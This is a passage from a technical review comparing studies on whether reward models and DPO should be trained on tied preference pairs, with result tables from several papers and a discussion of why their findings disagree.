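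Under this assumption, 50% labels give the correct margin, whereas under the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models they usually shrink it. But the assumption is demanding. In the version the team simulated, annotators never choose the less popular response and always call a tie when people are evenly split.

The team proves that finer labels never increase Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise. Labelling a tie as 50% instead of picking a winner at random makes the training data less random. The proof compares two ways of labelling the same pairs, so it supports soft labels over random winners but doesn't cover deleting ties.

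In the experiments, a reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied the preference probabilities for a dataset of about 77,000 pairs. The team adjusted these probabilities so that about half of the pairs would become ties, then trained two small reward models, one based on Llama 3.2 1B and one on Gemma 2 2B.

The first experiment changed only the labels on a fixed set of pairs. Allowing ties instead of forcing a winner raised accuracy on *RewardBench* from 76.7% to 80.2% for Llama and from 82.4% to 85.8% for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, the gains were at most 0.3 points.

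The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit. For half of the pairs to become ties, the better response must have had an average preference probability of about 75%. When the team drew forced winners at random from these probabilities, about a quarter of the pairs got the wrong winner. No pairs did when the team allowed ties, but real annotators who have a tie button still make mistakes on the pairs they don't call ties.

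The second experiment is closer to the decision a developer faces. Liu, Pan and colleagues fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, *RewardBench* | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, *RewardBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
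| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Training only on ties failed, as expected. With smaller shares of ties, accuracy on held-out pairs rose by up to 1.7 points, while the RewardBench results were mixed. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 1.8 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

Surprisingly, accuracy barely changed when ties replaced three quarters of the clear pairs. This might mean that ties are nearly as useful as clear pairs, or that 8,192 clear pairs were already enough. The team could have distinguished these explanations by training on those 8,192 pairs alone, but didn't. It argues, plausibly but without testing it, that dropping ties would perform even worse than the 0% row because fewer pairs would remain.

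Ties had a much larger effect on the size of the margins. The team measured loss against the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities. With 25% ties, this loss fell from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma and from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama. On a pair where the right preference is 65%, a loss of 6.48 corresponds to a margin of more than 18. Chen and colleagues found similar overconfidence in translation models trained without ties. (The 0.33 may not be comparable with the first experiment, where Llama had a loss of 0.57 even when it trained on the 27-billion-parameter model's own probabilities.)

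### Recorded ties in UltraFeedback and Arena data

*TODO* used recorded ties, which makes its evidence more relevant to existing datasets. It drew 20,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% ties (pairs with equal GPT-4 scores), and another 20,000 from Chatbot Arena votes, with either no ties or the natural rate of 17%. Its tie-aware version of DPO replaces the Bradley-Terry model with the Rao-Kupper model. Ordinary DPO trained on the same ties, with one response in each labelled the winner.

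The following results are for Mistral-7B on 1,500 test pairs from each source. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| SimPO | 77.8% | 76.4% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Tie-aware DPO | 77.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 78.5% |

Ordinary DPO did worse in both cases when ties with forced winners replaced clear pairs. On UltraFeedback, keeping ties and using the tie-aware loss scored the same as dropping them and using ordinary DPO, 76.4%. On Arena data, keeping ties was ahead by 1 point, about the margin of error expected from 1,500 test pairs.

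The Arena gain also depends on the tie threshold α, the logarithm of the tie parameter ν. The paper says that it used α = 0.5, but the tie-aware scores in this comparison match its separate results for α = 0.1. Those separate results allow a check of how much adding ties changed accuracy on Arena data at each setting:

| α | No ties | 17% ties | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.80% | 78.47% | +1.67 |
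| 0.2 | 77.00% | 77.93% | +0.93 |
| 0.5 | 77.53% | 77.87% | +0.34 |
| 0.8 | 77.27% | 76.40% | −0.87 |

On UltraFeedback, adding ties lowered accuracy at every setting that allowed a comparison.

Most of the tie-aware method's advantage over ordinary DPO comes from its margin term, not from ties. When trained without ties, it already led on *RewardBench* by 73.6 to 71.0 for Mistral and 76.0 to 75.0 for Llama 3 8B. On clear pairs, its loss is DPO with the same fixed margin term for every pair, so that lead must come from the margin term. Adding 10% ties raised its scores to 73.7 and 76.8, while 30% ties lowered them to 72.5 and 75.5.

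Results on six general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks are even harder to interpret. Mistral trained with ordinary DPO averaged 66.2 with no ties, 70.6 with 10% ties and 65.6 with 30%. Unstable training is a more likely explanation than the ties themselves, since it is hard to see why a few ties would add 4 points and a few more would undo the gain. For Llama, every average was between 70.4 and 71.1, and the model had scored 71.1 before any preference training.

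### Using preference strength

Developers don't have to choose between deleting weak preferences and treating them like strong ones. The margin term m in Llama 2's loss was one alternative:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)

For a given mix of verdicts, this raises the learned margin by m. Meta tried a small version, with values from 1 for the strongest preferences to 0 for the weakest, and a large version, with values starting at 3. The table compares the helpfulness reward model's agreement with annotators under each version.

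| Annotator's rating | No margin term | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All test pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margin term helped most on clear pairs, and the large version slightly hurt the closest ones. The overall gain was only half a point. Meta removed the term for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew. Meta also began discarding the lower two preference levels, so the Llama 3 results don't show whether deleting weak preferences was better than keeping them with a small margin term.

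For HelpSteer2, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared training reward models on annotators' preferences with regression, which trains them to predict each response's rating separately. They also tried different ways of using preference strength and got the best results by multiplying each pair's loss by its strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". A tie, with a strength of zero, would add nothing to the loss, so keeping ties would have the same effect as deleting them.

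Their best reward model combined both approaches and scored 94.1% on *RewardBench*, the highest score at the time (October 2024). Regression doesn't require one response to be better than the other, so it can learn from two responses with equal ratings by giving both the same target. The combined method can therefore still use direct evidence that two responses are about equally helpful, even though ties were dropped from the preference data. The result doesn't show how much that evidence contributed, because the method also differed in other ways.

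### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main experiments on existing pairs. In the studies that kept the original winner, the loss could not represent a tie.

| Study | How it identified ties or suspect pairs | Number of training pairs | Label for those pairs | Ties in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Average margin of ten reward models | Equal groups | Original or reversed winner, or soft label | No |
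| Lin and colleagues | Small margin from one reward model | Smaller after filtering, with random subsets for comparison | Original winner | No |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Reward model prefers the other response | Smaller after filtering | Original winner | No |
| Liu, Pan and colleagues | Simulated from a reward model | Fixed at 32,768 | 50% | No |
| *TODO* | Equal GPT-4 scores or human tie votes | Fixed at 20,000 | Tie or forced winner | No |
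| Chen and colleagues | Closest automatic scores or smallest DPO margins | Larger with ties | Tie or nominal winner | Yes, in one experiment |

Defining a close pair by a reward model's margin is particularly misleading because the filter removes the ties the model had least to learn from. A filter like Lin and colleagues' keeps the large-margin ties that Moya and colleagues found most useful, but with one response labeled as the winner. If the model scores a longer answer far above an equally good short one, the pair counts as a clear preference.

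Fixing the number of training pairs also changes which datasets are compared. Suppose annotators make 20,000 comparisons and call 4,000 of them ties. A developer can train on the 16,000 clear pairs or on all 20,000. *TODO* instead compares 16,000 clear pairs and 4,000 ties with 20,000 clear pairs. At the same tie rate, collecting 20,000 clear pairs would take 25,000 comparisons, so this test is unfairly hard on ties. The results of Liu, Pan and colleagues are therefore encouraging, since training with ties performed about as well even when the ties replaced clear pairs.

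When Chen and colleagues added ties to an unchanged set of clear pairs, the effect depended on the loss function. Ordinary DPO, with a winner forced on each tie, did slightly worse with the ties than without them, as it did in *TODO*. Deleting a tie is therefore probably better than inventing a winner for it, but these results don't show that deleting it is better than giving it a 50% label.

Nearly all of these experiments tested models on pairs with a winner or on general benchmarks. The test in *TODO* included no ties, and its tie-aware model with α = 0.5 couldn't have predicted one anyway. Even when the model scores two responses equally, it gives a tie a 24% chance and each response a 38% chance of winning, so a tie is never its most likely outcome. Such tests suggest that training on suitably labeled ties does little harm to a model's ability to pick winners, but they can't measure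 any gain on equally good responses.
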